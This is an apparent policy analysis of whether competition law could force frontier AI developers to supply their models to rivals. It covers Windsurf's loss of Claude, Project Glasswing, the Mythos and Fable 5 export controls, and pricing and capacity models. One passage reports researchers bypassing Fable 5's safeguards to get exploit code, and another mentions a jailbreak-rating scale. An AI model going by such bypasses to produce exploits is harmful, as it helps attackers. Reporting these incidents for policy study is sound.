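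Later events support only part of the forecast. OpenAI had an early lead and far more users than anyone else, but Anthropic and Google caught up. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by 2025 its models had briefly held the largest share of usage on OpenRouter. The German think tank cep had warned in 2024 about high fixed costs and switching costs. Two years later, its new assessment, *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas), concluded that competition between models had intensified and that no "winner-takes-most" market had yet emerged.

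Entry has become rare among developers of closed models. Demirer and colleagues counted 85 model developers on OpenRouter in December 2025, about twice as many as in January, but only ten had closed models, the same number as in April. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) offers an explanation. When firms compete by spending on quality, a bigger market leads them to spend more, so fixed costs grow along with sales and the number of firms stays small. This theory predicts a few large developers rather than one, which is close to the current market.

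The number of frontier developers could still fall. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that if AI investment collapses, as railway investment once did, the strongest firms may absorb the weaker ones. A developer could also keep its lead longer if its models greatly speed up its own research. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) considers four possible futures, only one of which has frontier models that are both hard to replace and too expensive for most companies to build. An essential-facility claim would be strongest in that future.

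The law professor Barnett (2026) argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that regulators are trying to punish offences before anyone has committed them. Barnett points out that technology leaders such as Nokia and BlackBerry lost their positions quickly, that specialized models give newcomers a way in, and that free open-weight models threaten any firm that charges for access. The article gave Microsoft and OpenAI the largest shares of the model market at the end of 2025. Menlo already ranked Anthropic ahead of them by then, which supports Barnett's view that early shares are a poor basis for intervention.

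The phone example is less reassuring than Barnett suggests. Google's free Android system displaced Nokia, but Google then became dominant itself, and European authorities have been ordering it to open its platforms ever since. Barnett also infers that capital is no barrier to entry from the large sums investors have put into AI start-ups, including almost $99 billion into independent developers of general models. A better reading is that the barrier is very high and a few companies have overcome it.

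Disruption may also leave the old leader in place. *What if disruption really happens* (Goehsl, 2026) argues that a successful newcomer often creates a new kind of demand and controls it, while the established firm keeps its existing customers. AI seems to fit this pattern in part, since OpenAI still has the largest audience for consumer chat and Anthropic grew mainly by selling to businesses. An authority that treated "AI models" as a single market might find healthy competition and miss a dominant firm in one segment.

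### Short leads and single abilities

A developer could harm companies that buy its models without dominating for long. For example, it could reserve each new model for its own coding assistant for three months before selling it to others. Every few months its assistant would be clearly the best available, and competing assistants would lose customers during that time. If another developer then took the lead and did the same, those competitors would face a series of short monopolies, which economists sometimes call serial monopoly.

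If an application loses access to a leading model, the damage depends on whether its customers come back. The a16z report *State of AI* found that people who switch to a model with an important new ability tend to stay with it, which makes it plausible that a model with a major advance is indispensable. The report also found that some models kept loyal users without leading on benchmarks. This suggests that an application could survive a period with a slightly weaker model without much lasting harm.

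Competition law is poorly suited to leads that last only months. Under the Commission's 2009 document, which the new Guidelines replaced, a firm that could keep prices high for about two years was normally considered dominant. American courts also look for lasting market power. Even the WhatsApp order, which was unusually quick, took almost eight months, longer than most models stay in front. A claimant would do better to show that one developer repeatedly regains the lead and withholds each new model from competitors, because a court could then assess the pattern instead of a single model. Anthropic's recent results make such a pattern easier to imagine than it was in 2025, but a few months in front are not enough to prove it.

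A large lead in one ability would make a stronger case for indispensability. Overall scores can hide such a lead, since a model that is average at most tasks may be the only one that can do a particular job. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, about twice the general gap that Raschka measured in December. If only one developer's model could reliably find a certain kind of software flaw, as may briefly have been true of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, a security firm could not replace it with a cheaper model that missed those flaws.

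The relevant market might then consist of models that can do that job, and the developer would have all of it. The security firm would still have to show that no other developer was likely to catch up soon. Six months may be a long time for a firm whose competitors already have the model, and the 2026 Guidelines take such delays into account. But *Bronner* gives little weight to one applicant's difficulties.

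## When have developers withheld their models, and would a court object?

AI developers have refused access mainly in two situations. Sometimes they cut off a customer because a rival developer owned it or was about to buy it. At other times they kept a powerful new model off general sale and supplied it only to chosen partners. No court appears to have ruled on either, but enough facts are public to compare both kinds of refusal with the American and European tests.

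### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf started in 2021 with a tool for getting more work out of computer chips and turned to AI coding a year later. By April 2025 it had $100 million in annualized revenue and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion, Ramzanali and Rajan write. In early May the press reported that they had reached a deal.

Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose nearly all its direct capacity for the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models within five days. Windsurf announced this on 3 June in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the website of its later owner, Cognition, and said it had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity". It found some Claude capacity at other companies that host the models, but not enough at such short notice. Users on its free plan could keep using Claude only through their own Anthropic accounts.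 Windsurf also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter and recommended the model as "a strong alternative".

A spokesperson for Anthropic said the company was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after Windsurf's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told a conference that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Kaplan gave OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf as the main reason and the shortage of computing power as a second one.

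OpenAI never completed the purchase, partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. In July Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other leading staff and to license its technology. A few days later Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. On 16 July, two days after the press reported that sale, Windsurf told its paying users that they had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than the ones it had lost.

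Anthropic probably cut off Windsurf more to keep Claude away from OpenAI, its main competitor upstream, than to protect Claude Code from Windsurf. About six weeks later, Anthropic was supplying Windsurf again under its new owner, Cognition, even though Cognition's Devin also competed with Claude Code. This quick return of access weakens Brookings's description of the cut-off as a "kill switch" that a dominant supplier used against a downstream competitor.

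That is little comfort to application firms. If a supplier cuts off any customer that a rival developer buys, those customers are worth less to rival developers, and their founders have fewer ways to sell. OpenAI's notice to Cursor in August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, followed the same pattern, although OpenAI proposed to keep supplying existing models for another eleven weeks.

### Rival developers and outside tools

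In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude but let it keep access for benchmarking and safety tests. Anthropic accused OpenAI's engineers of breaking its terms by using Claude Code in the weeks before GPT-5's launch. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped staff at Elon Musk's xAI from using Claude through Cursor. Ramzanali and Rajan consider this an abuse of Anthropic's position as a gatekeeper, because Cursor was Anthropic's customer and xAI was Cursor's.

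Neither OpenAI nor xAI would have much of an essential-facility claim, because they wanted Claude as a tool for their own programmers and each had built frontier models without it. Cursor's position was a little different, since it lost some of the value of a service it sold to xAI. If Anthropic had made Cursor promise to turn away certain customers as a condition of continued supply, Cursor could have tried to argue that this was a conditional refusal like the one in *Lorain Journal*.

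Also in January, Anthropic blocked outside coding tools such as OpenCode from running on customers' flat-rate Claude subscriptions. The tools had been identifying themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. They could still connect through the API, but API customers pay for every token, which can cost a heavy user several times as much as a subscription. The toolmakers therefore had a complaint about price, since Anthropic was selling its own coding assistant with a large allowance of Claude on terms no competitor could match. That complaint would be hard to pursue in America under *linkLine*, but in Europe the toolmakers could allege a margin squeeze if Anthropic was dominant.

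### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic did not put it on general sale, because the same ability would help attackers. Instead, it gave members of a new programme, Project Glasswing, access to the model for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and two large security vendors, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and offered up to $100 million in credits towards its use. Partners could reach the model through Anthropic's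 API or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), applicants had to meet the company's security requirements and have code that could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced security tools, and predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months.

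A model in the same class went on general release on 9 June, about nine weeks after the first announcement. That day AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, opened Claude Fable 5 to all its customers. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards, only to the small group that already had Mythos Preview. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling cyberattacks. Ordinary application firms could now buy most of the capabilities of Anthropic's best model, but security firms outside the small group still had no access to the cyber capabilities they needed most.

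### The June export controls

Three days later, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

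The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including some from OpenAI and Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases.

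The order did not name Mythos Preview, the older version. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of the roughly 200 organisations with the preview therefore kept it, including Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos. For two weeks, these organisations had access that a new customer could not get by signing a contract.

Allied governments got no exemption. British officials asked the White House for one and were told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, probably never had access, although the same article lists it among the organisations that lost it. Anthropic had offered to make ENISA the first EU body in Glasswing, but The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic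 under a US export cloud* reports that they were still discussing terms when the order came, and Outlook Business reports that ENISA was then refused entry.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), OpenAI was also limiting a new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request.

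ENISA waited until September for access to Mythos 5. An EU spokesman confirmed on the 10th that the agency was testing the model, and added that it already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). By then Anthropic had produced a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency still could not access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

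### How the tests apply

ENISA is the best-known organisation that Anthropic kept waiting, but these tests would not help it, because they protect competition between businesses and ENISA does not compete with anyone. A better claimant would be a security company that Anthropic left out of Glasswing while admitting its competitors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The table compares this hypothetical company's claim with the one Windsurf could have brought in June 2025.

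| Test and element | Windsurf | Security company refused Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| **All four tests:** market power | Doubtful. OpenAI and Google sold competing models. | Arguable for a few months, if the market is limited to models with similar security skills. |
| ***MCI*:** a monopolist controls the facility | Anthropic controlled Claude, but probably had no monopoly. | Anthropic controlled Mythos. Monopoly depends on the same narrow market. |
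| ***MCI*:** the competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it | Windsurf could not easily train such a model, but it could buy others. | Fairly strong. The company could not train one, and might find no equal on sale. |
| ***MCI*:** denial to a competitor | Mostly met. Windsurf competed with Claude Code and kept only indirect access. | Met on its face, since Anthropic sells a security product. That product ran on public models. |
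| ***MCI*:** supply is feasible | Disputed. Anthropic had supplied Windsurf before, but said it lacked capacity. | Technically yes, through the existing API. Anthropic would object on safety grounds. |
| ***Aspen*:** earlier voluntary dealing | Yes. Windsurf was a paying customer. | No. |
| ***Aspen*:** refusal to sell on the terms others get | Yes, if Windsurf offered the normal price. | Partly. Partners had a set price, but the public never did. |
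| ***Aspen*:** sacrifice of short-term profit | Weak. Anthropic could sell scarce capacity to someone else. | Weak. Anthropic gave up sales to almost everyone, not just to a competitor. |
| ***Bronner*:** the input is indispensable | No. Windsurf switched users to Gemini and other models. | Possible but hard to prove, since older tools and models also find flaws. |
| ***Bronner*:** refusal eliminates all competition from the applicant | No. Windsurf stayed in business. | Unlikely within a few months. |
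| ***Bronner*:** no objective justification | Disputed, because of the shortage. | Disputed, because of the risk of misuse. |
| ***Android Auto*:** built for others to use | Yes. Anthropic sold Claude through a public API. | Arguable. About 50 organisations had access, later about 200. |
| ***Android Auto*:** refusal can harm competition | Plausible. Some users left for competing tools. | Plausible, if admitted competitors won customers as a result. |
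| ***Android Auto*:** no security or technical reason | Fairly good for Windsurf, unless the shortage was severe. | Security would be Anthropic's main defence. |

Windsurf's case is strongest under *Aspen* and *Android Auto*, because Anthropic had chosen to sell Claude to outsiders and to Windsurf in particular. A court would not have to design a new product or set a price from scratch. Under the Commission's 2026 Guidelines, Windsurf would also not have to show that access to Claude was indispensable, because it was an existing customer. But these arguments all require Anthropic to have had market power, which it probably did not have in mid-2025.

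The shortage of computing power creates a second difficulty in America. The Colorado ski company gave up ticket sales it could easily have made, whereas a developer whose chips are busy gives up nothing by dropping one customer if another will pay the same price for the capacity. Windsurf could reply that the shortage did not explain why it was the customer dropped. Kaplan's remark about OpenAI would support that reply, as would the five days' notice, since a supplier that was only short of chips could have reduced everyone's allowance a little or phased Windsurf out over several months.

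European law is more favourable to claimants on this point because they need not prove that the dominant firm sacrificed profit. A real shortage could still justify a refusal. The authority would probably want to know how Anthropic rationed its capacity and whether it limited Claude Code as well as outside customers.

Around the time it widened Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code for flaws. That makes Anthropic a competitor of the excluded security company, as *MCI* requires. But Claude Security ran on public models such as Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy. Anthropic could therefore argue, following *AliveCor*, that Mythos was not essential for competing with Claude Security.

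The company would mainly object that CrowdStrike had Mythos and it did not. American refusal-to-deal law gives little help against a supplier that merely prefers some customers to others, but Article 102 specifically forbids a dominant firm from applying different conditions to equivalent transactions when this puts some trading partners at a competitive disadvantage. In *MEO* (2018) the Court of Justice required evidence that such treatment could distort competition between the trading partners. Anthropic would also deny that the transactions were equivalent if its partners had passed a security check that the excluded company had not.

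Mythos Preview had a price, a working API and paying users, so an order to give one more company access would have resembled the one in *Otter Tail*. A model that a developer kept entirely for its own staff would fit neither *Aspen* nor *Android Auto*, so the applicant would face *Trinko* in America and *Bronner* in Europe.

A claim about the weeks when the export order was in force would be weaker still, since competition law does not punish a firm for obeying its government. American citizens had a slightly better argument than foreign customers, because the order did not forbid Anthropic to serve them. The company cut them off only because it could not tell them apart from foreign customers. *MCI* suggests that a court would accept that reason if Anthropic reasonably believed it had no other way to comply.

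*hiQ v. LinkedIn* is a warning to firms that build a business on someone else's service. hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles and used them to tell employers which of their staff were likely to leave. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017. hiQ won an early order that kept its access open by arguing that LinkedIn was interfering with its customer contracts. But in 2020 a federal judge in California dismissed its antitrust claims, including one based on essential facilities, and found that hiQ had not adequately defined the market it accused LinkedIn of monopolizing. Windsurf, unlike hiQ, was a paying customer, but it would also have had to define a market in an antitrust suit. It might have had a better case under its contract with Anthropic, depending on how much notice the contract required.

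### Was Glasswing a club of competitors?

American courts treat groups of competitors more strictly than single firms, so an excluded company might try to compare Glasswing with the railroads in *Terminal Railroad*. The comparison has some basis, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own models, and CrowdStrike competes with Palo Alto Networks. All of them had a tool that their competitors outside the programme could not buy. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic.

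But Anthropic alone appears to have chosen Glasswing's partners. Unlike the railroads, the partners do not own the facility, and no published account suggests that they voted on applicants. A company does not conspire against those left out merely by accepting a supplier's offer.

The excluded company could answer that section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, not joint ownership. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a San Francisco appliance shop accused a department store of persuading manufacturers and distributors not to supply it. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead, even though each supplier controlled its own goods. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), the Seventh Circuit upheld a finding that the retailer had organized a boycott of discount warehouse clubs through separate conversations with toy makers, each of which agreed on condition that its competitors did the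 same. If Glasswing partners had agreed among themselves to keep a competitor out and persuaded Anthropic to go along, Anthropic's control over the final decision would not be a defense for them.

A private understanding between Anthropic and a single partner would be harder to challenge in court. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to apply the automatic ban on group boycotts where one buyer had agreed with one supplier to drop another supplier. The excluded company would have to prove that the understanding harmed competition as a whole.

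There is no public evidence of either kind of agreement. Anthropic's stated criteria concern an applicant's security and the damage an attack on it could do. The Supreme Court faulted the Associated Press's rules for counting competition with an existing member against an applicant, and Anthropic's criteria do not do this with its existing partners. On the public evidence, Glasswing was one firm choosing whom to sell to, so the more lenient rule in *Trinko* applies.

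That could change if developers began to decide together who may have dangerous models. After the export order, Anthropic started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The draft scores each technique by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. The scale itself excludes nobody, but if the same companies agreed not to supply customers who failed a shared security check, a rejected customer could no longer turn to another developer, and a court would have good reason to look at *Terminal Railroad* again.

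## Would a duty to deal help or harm innovation?

A duty to deal may reduce investment in training frontier models, because developers would have to sell access to their competitors. It may also increase investment in applications, because a model's developer could not cut off the companies that build on it. The size of both effects depends on how often a developer would want to shut out a competing application.

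### When refusal pays

Suppose a developer sells access to its model to an independent firm that makes a coding assistant, and also offers an assistant of its own. The figures here are invented. Both assistants cost $30 a month. Computing costs the developer $10 per user, and it charges the independent firm $16, for a wholesale margin of $6 per user. On each user of its own assistant, the developer earns $15 after paying $10 for computing and $5 for everything else.

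If the developer cuts off a firm with 100 users, it gives up $600 a month. It needs 40 of those users to switch to its own assistant to make up the loss, because 40 × $15 = $600. In general, refusal pays when

share of users who switch × retail margin > wholesale margin.

The break-even share here is $6 ÷ $15, or 40%.

How many users switch depends mainly on the available alternatives. If the independent firm can quickly move to another good model, most users will probably stay with it and the developer will lose money. If no other model does the job nearly as well, many users will switch. The developer is therefore most tempted to exclude the firm when the model is closest to being indispensable.

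The example also shows a weakness in the American profit-sacrifice test. If 60 users switch, the developer gains $900 and loses $600, so it profits immediately. Because it has sacrificed nothing, a court following *Novell v. Microsoft* would rule in its favor. If only 20 switch, it loses a net $300 a month and looks liable, although its rival has probably kept more customers.

Erik Hovenkamp notes that the *Novell* court knew a monopolist could harm competition while still making money, but preferred to err on the side of leaving firms free. A few courts instead ask whether the refusal would make economic sense if it excluded nobody. The developer would fail that test in both cases, because it would lose $600 without the users it takes from its rival.

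### Why not just raise the price?

Economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago, including Robert Bork and Richard Posner, argued that a monopolist usually has no reason to exclude anyone, because it can take its profit by charging more for the input. The independent firm in the example also spends $5 per user on everything except the model, so it could pay up to $25 for the model and still break even. At that price, the developer would earn $15 on each of the firm's users, the same as it earns on its own. If the developer cut the firm off, it would gain nothing on users who switched to its product and lose $15 on each user who did not.

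The developer would gain even more from a better independent assistant. If users would pay $34 for it, the developer could charge $29 for the model and earn $19 per user. On this view, good applications make a monopolist's model more valuable, so a refusal to deal probably has an innocent explanation.

The Chicago objection fails if something stops the developer from raising its wholesale price. A public price list can do this, because a developer that charged coding assistants $25 would have to charge hospitals and banks $25 too. Competition from other models can also keep the price down, but then the developer may not be dominant and the law may not apply. The objection is therefore strongest when the developer is a true monopolist, and a duty to deal would bind only firms of that kind.

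It also fails when an application firm might become a competitor upstream. Cursor started by buying models and later built its own, Composer. Hovenkamp recognizes that a supplier may fear this, and a developer with that fear could rationally turn down a high wholesale price today to protect its model business later. A US federal appeals court dealt with a similar threat in 2001, when it found that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly by obstructing Netscape's web browser, which might have let programs run without depending on Windows.

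### Worse service instead of refusal

A developer can also weaken a competitor without cutting it off. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Gaston Besanson of the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella models a developer that chooses the speed and reliability of the service it gives other firms. The developer has its own application and competes with rivals that are identical to one another. Each application's quality is a weighted average of the service it receives and its maker's effort. Consumers choose by quality and price, under a standard formula in which a better product wins a larger share of the market but never all of it. Better service costs the developer more to provide but attracts more rivals, which pay for access.

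The developer gives its own application better service than its rivals get when

α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η ÷ q.

On the left, α is the weight of service in an application's quality, m is the developer's margin on its own application, S is that application's market share and s is the share of each rival. Together they measure what the developer gains by improving its own service and worsening its rivals' service. On the right, p is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, η is how strongly entry responds to service quality, and q is the quality rivals receive. Together they measure the revenue the developer loses when rivals leave or switch to another supplier. The trade-off is the same as in the coding example, except that the developer reduces quality gradually instead of refusing access completely.

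Besanson also finds that poor service from a model's developer discourages rivals from innovating. Faster, more reliable service attracts more users to a rival's application, so the rival earns more from each improvement. Worse service harms the application directly and also gives the rival less reason to improve it. A developer may even offer good service while other firms are choosing a model, then let it deteriorate once switching has become expensive. Firms that expect this may never start building applications.

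Besanson models a single developer because some customers are tied to one supplier even when others exist. He accepts that the incentive to discriminate weakens where customers use software that sends requests to several AI models. He also warns that many of his inputs are judgments and that different assumptions about demand could change some results. In April 2026 he found no public evidence that Anthropic was favouring Claude Code over competing assistants.

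The paper's model is more useful for showing what makes discrimination attractive than for measuring it, and its numbers for individual companies deserve little weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paper puts the gap between the service Google gives itself and the service it gives others at 0.27. But with the values it states for Google (α = 0.8, m = 0.4 and 20 rivals), the left side of the condition cannot exceed about 0.08 whatever the market shares, even before the formula subtracts lost revenue. The estimate that discrimination costs society $66 billion a year is no firmer, because it multiplies the number of users by an assumed loss per user.

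### The case for a strict standard

Zapata Sevilla assumes that some developers have market power but still thinks authorities should rarely order them to give access. His main concern is investment. Supporters of a broader duty reply that large technology companies have already earned enough from their existing monopolies to pay for their research. He answers that one must also count their failures, such as Windows Phone and the social network Google Plus. A company that must share its successes but pays for its failures alone will take fewer risks.

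He also argues that a developer's move into applications can increase competition. He draws on the competition scholar Nicolas Petit, who describes the largest technology companies as monopolists in their core markets that compete with each other in new ones. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and added ChatGPT to its search engine, Bing, to challenge Google. Google added AI to its office software, a market Microsoft dominated. A rule that made such moves less profitable might have protected the older monopolies.

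Zapata Sevilla concedes that *Bronner*'s indispensability condition may be too strict for digital markets. He would relax it and focus on why a firm refused to deal, using objective evidence of intent such as the sacrifice of short-term profit in *Aspen Skiing*. Under his test, an authority could find an abuse only if a wish to exclude all competition was the sole explanation for the refusal.

This test would excuse too many refusals to deal. The developer in the coding example makes no sacrifice if 60 users switch, and a developer can nearly always give another reason for refusing, such as a shortage of chips. European law has also moved away from such a strict standard since he wrote, most clearly in *Android Auto*.

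His investment argument is much stronger for model weights than for API access. A developer that must keep selling API access at $16 still earns $6 on each of its rival's users and $15 on each of its own. It loses only what it would have gained by excluding the rival. Hovenkamp compares such exclusion with tying, in which a company sells one product only to customers who also buy another. Courts do not accept the defence that a monopoly on the first product is too small a reward for inventing it. He adds that ending the exclusion gives both the developer and its rival more reason to improve their applications, since each has to win customers on quality and price.

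A duty to deal could still raise prices for other customers. Some developers may sell API access cheaply because they expect to profit from their own applications, and a duty that reduced those profits might lead them to charge everyone more. Apple made a similar argument against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, which wanted to open its own app store on the iPhone. Apple said its income from apps allowed it to sell iPhones for less, which Epic disputed. An AI developer making the same claim should have to support it with its accounts.

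### Innovation in applications

Writing for Brookings, Asad Ramzanali and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the FCC, argue that applications will matter more to the future of AI than ever-larger models. Most start-ups cannot afford to train a competitive model, and the companies that supply them with models are moving into the same markets. OpenAI, for example, has bought application companies in coding, personal finance and health. Its start-up fund has invested in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that this investment gives OpenAI a reason to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups that use its models.

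The threat of exclusion could reduce investment even if no developer carried it out. Suppose an application costs $20 million to build and has a one-in-four chance of being worth $100 million. Its expected value is $25 million, so it is worth funding. If investors think there is a 30% chance that the supplier would destroy a successful product by cutting it off, the expected value falls to $17.5 million, less than the cost of building it, and they won't fund it. This harm is hard to prove or rule out because the product would never be built.

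There is little sign so far that the threat has reduced overall investment in AI applications. Start-ups have kept building on other companies' models, and Cursor's owners sold it for $60 billion. Investors may still be avoiding products that a developer is likely to offer itself, but Ramzanali and Wheeler do not measure this, and nor do Ramzanali and Rajan. Their main example is Windsurf, which Anthropic resumed supplying within weeks.

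Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* compares model developers with the owners of telecommunications, transport and banking infrastructure, whom lawmakers have barred from discriminating. The comparison shows that such rules are possible, but the rise in patenting after the break-up of AT&T is better evidence that access can promote innovation. However, the break-up also removed AT&T's reason to discriminate.

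A duty to deal also protects more innovation when the application firm builds more of the product itself. In the passage the court cited in *AliveCor*, Hovenkamp imagines Apple launching an air-quality app that uses thousands of Apple's own sensors. A competitor that wanted to use those sensors would need Apple to supply most of its product, whereas a developer whose app only needed to connect to Facebook would have built the app itself.

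A coding assistant falls somewhere in between. Its maker designs the editor and decides which files the model sees, but the model writes most of the code. A firm that trained its own model to handle part of the work, as Cursor did, would have a better claim than one that had added little more than a new interface to Claude.

### Who sets the price?

A duty to deal has little effect without a limit on price. If a court ordered the developer in the coding example to supply its rival but let it charge $26, the rival would lose a dollar on every user. American courts have recognized that an offer on unreasonable terms can amount to a refusal to deal.

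But a court that set the price itself would become a regulator. It might start with the $10 cost of computing and add a share of the cost of training. If training cost $5 billion and the model served a billion monthly subscriptions over its life, that share would be $5 per subscription and the price would be $15. With a third as many subscriptions, the share would be $15, the price would be $25, and the rival would earn nothing. To set the right price, the court would have to forecast the model's sales.

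Another method subtracts what the developer saves by not serving the user itself from its retail price. In the example, that gives $30 − $5 = $25. In *Telecom v. Clear* (1994), a dispute over telephone connections in New Zealand, the Privy Council in London accepted a rule of this kind. Such a rule protects the owner's investment, but also any monopoly profit included in the retail price.

Setting a low price would give the developer much more to gain from driving users away with slow service, so the court would also have to monitor quality. If a court cut the price of the model from $16 to $12, the developer's wholesale margin would fall from $6 to $2, and the break-even switching share would fall from 40% to about 13%. *The Inference Bottleneck* likewise finds that discrimination increases as the access price falls, and rejects cost-based pricing because it would reduce innovation.

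Hovenkamp avoids most of these calculations with a different remedy. If the owner already sells the input to other companies, the court can order it to give the rival the same terms. For example, a court could order Apple to accept a competing app at the commission it charges everyone else. Under the cautious version of his proposal, courts would intervene only if this remedy were enough. A more flexible version would let a plaintiff show that the court had another practical way to set the terms.

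This remedy suits a public API well. The developer could respond by raising its price for everyone, but it would lose business from hospitals, banks and other customers that don't compete with it. This deterrent will weaken if developers launch their own applications in more fields. The remedy is harder to apply to private contracts, and it offers little help with model weights or unreleased models.

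### Who gets the computing power?

A developer may not have enough computing power to serve everyone, even at a fair price. Hovenkamp would not impose a duty to deal if the rival's use would stop the owner from using the facility. His example is a factory that already runs day and night. Making the owner share it would move production from one company to another without producing more for consumers. A full data centre is similar. Moving capacity could still help innovation if the rival would do something new with it, but a court is poorly equipped to judge whether it would.

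A shortage also makes exclusion cheaper. Suppose the developer in the coding example has a waiting list of other customers willing to pay $16. If it cuts off the independent firm and only ten of the firm's 100 users switch to the developer, it earns $150 from them and $540 from selling the remaining capacity to waiting customers. Its total is $690, compared with $600 before. The share of users who must switch for the developer to break even falls from 40% to zero. The shortage therefore gives the developer a genuine reason to drop a customer and a stronger incentive to choose its competitor.

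*Monopolization in Generative AI Market* examines a similar problem among AI developers' suppliers, where a dominant cloud company stops selling them computing power and uses it for its own models. The refusal would look like an attempt to exclude competitors if the company had computing power to spare, and like ordinary competition if its models improved greatly. If they improved only slightly, a court would have to work out the company's motive, and under the strictest American decisions any conceivable business reason would justify the refusal. A developer that moved capacity from its customers to its own coding assistant could use the same defence.

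Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer has moved capacity. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, some users complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse and suspected the company of diverting computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. *The Inference Bottleneck* points out that ordinary shortages or changes in how people used the model could have caused the same pattern, and that only repeated, controlled measurements could settle the question.

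A court could avoid the question of motive by ordering equal cuts. If the developer was 20% short of capacity, every customer and the developer's own applications would get 20% less. But customers who expected a shortage would then ask for more than they needed. Charging them for reserved capacity even if they didn't use it would discourage this, though it would favour firms with plenty of cash. Companies normally respond to a shortage by raising prices, which a court order might prevent.

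It would be easier to protect only what an existing customer already buys, at its current price, until the customer has had time to switch models. Such an order could have given Windsurf months to adjust instead of five days, without requiring Anthropic to find more chips. It would not help a start-up that had never been a customer.

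## Would forced access reduce the concentration of power?

A leading AI developer could hold at least three kinds of power. It can decide whether businesses that depend on its models survive. It can use its best models to do AI research faster than its competitors and so extend its lead. The developer, or a government that controls it, could use superior AI to gain an advantage in politics, espionage or war. A duty to deal targets the first kind of power and does much less to limit the other two.

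### Access without control

If Anthropic had owed Cursor a duty to deal, it could not have credibly threatened to cut Cursor off. That would have reduced Anthropic's power even if Anthropic never meant to carry out the threat, because a firm that fears losing its supplier will avoid annoying that supplier, in public debate as well as in business.

But Cursor would still have had no control over Claude. A developer decides what its next model will be good at, which requests its safeguards block, and when to retire a version that customers have built on. A court can forbid the developer to discriminate between customers in these decisions, but the court can't easily object to a decision that treats them all alike, even if that decision suits the developer.

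A duty to deal could also make customers more dependent on the leading developers. With a legal right to buy Claude on fair terms, Cursor would have had less reason to spend money on building Composer, and without Composer there would be one fewer alternative to those developers' models. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court feared that forced sharing could reduce rivals' investment in this way.

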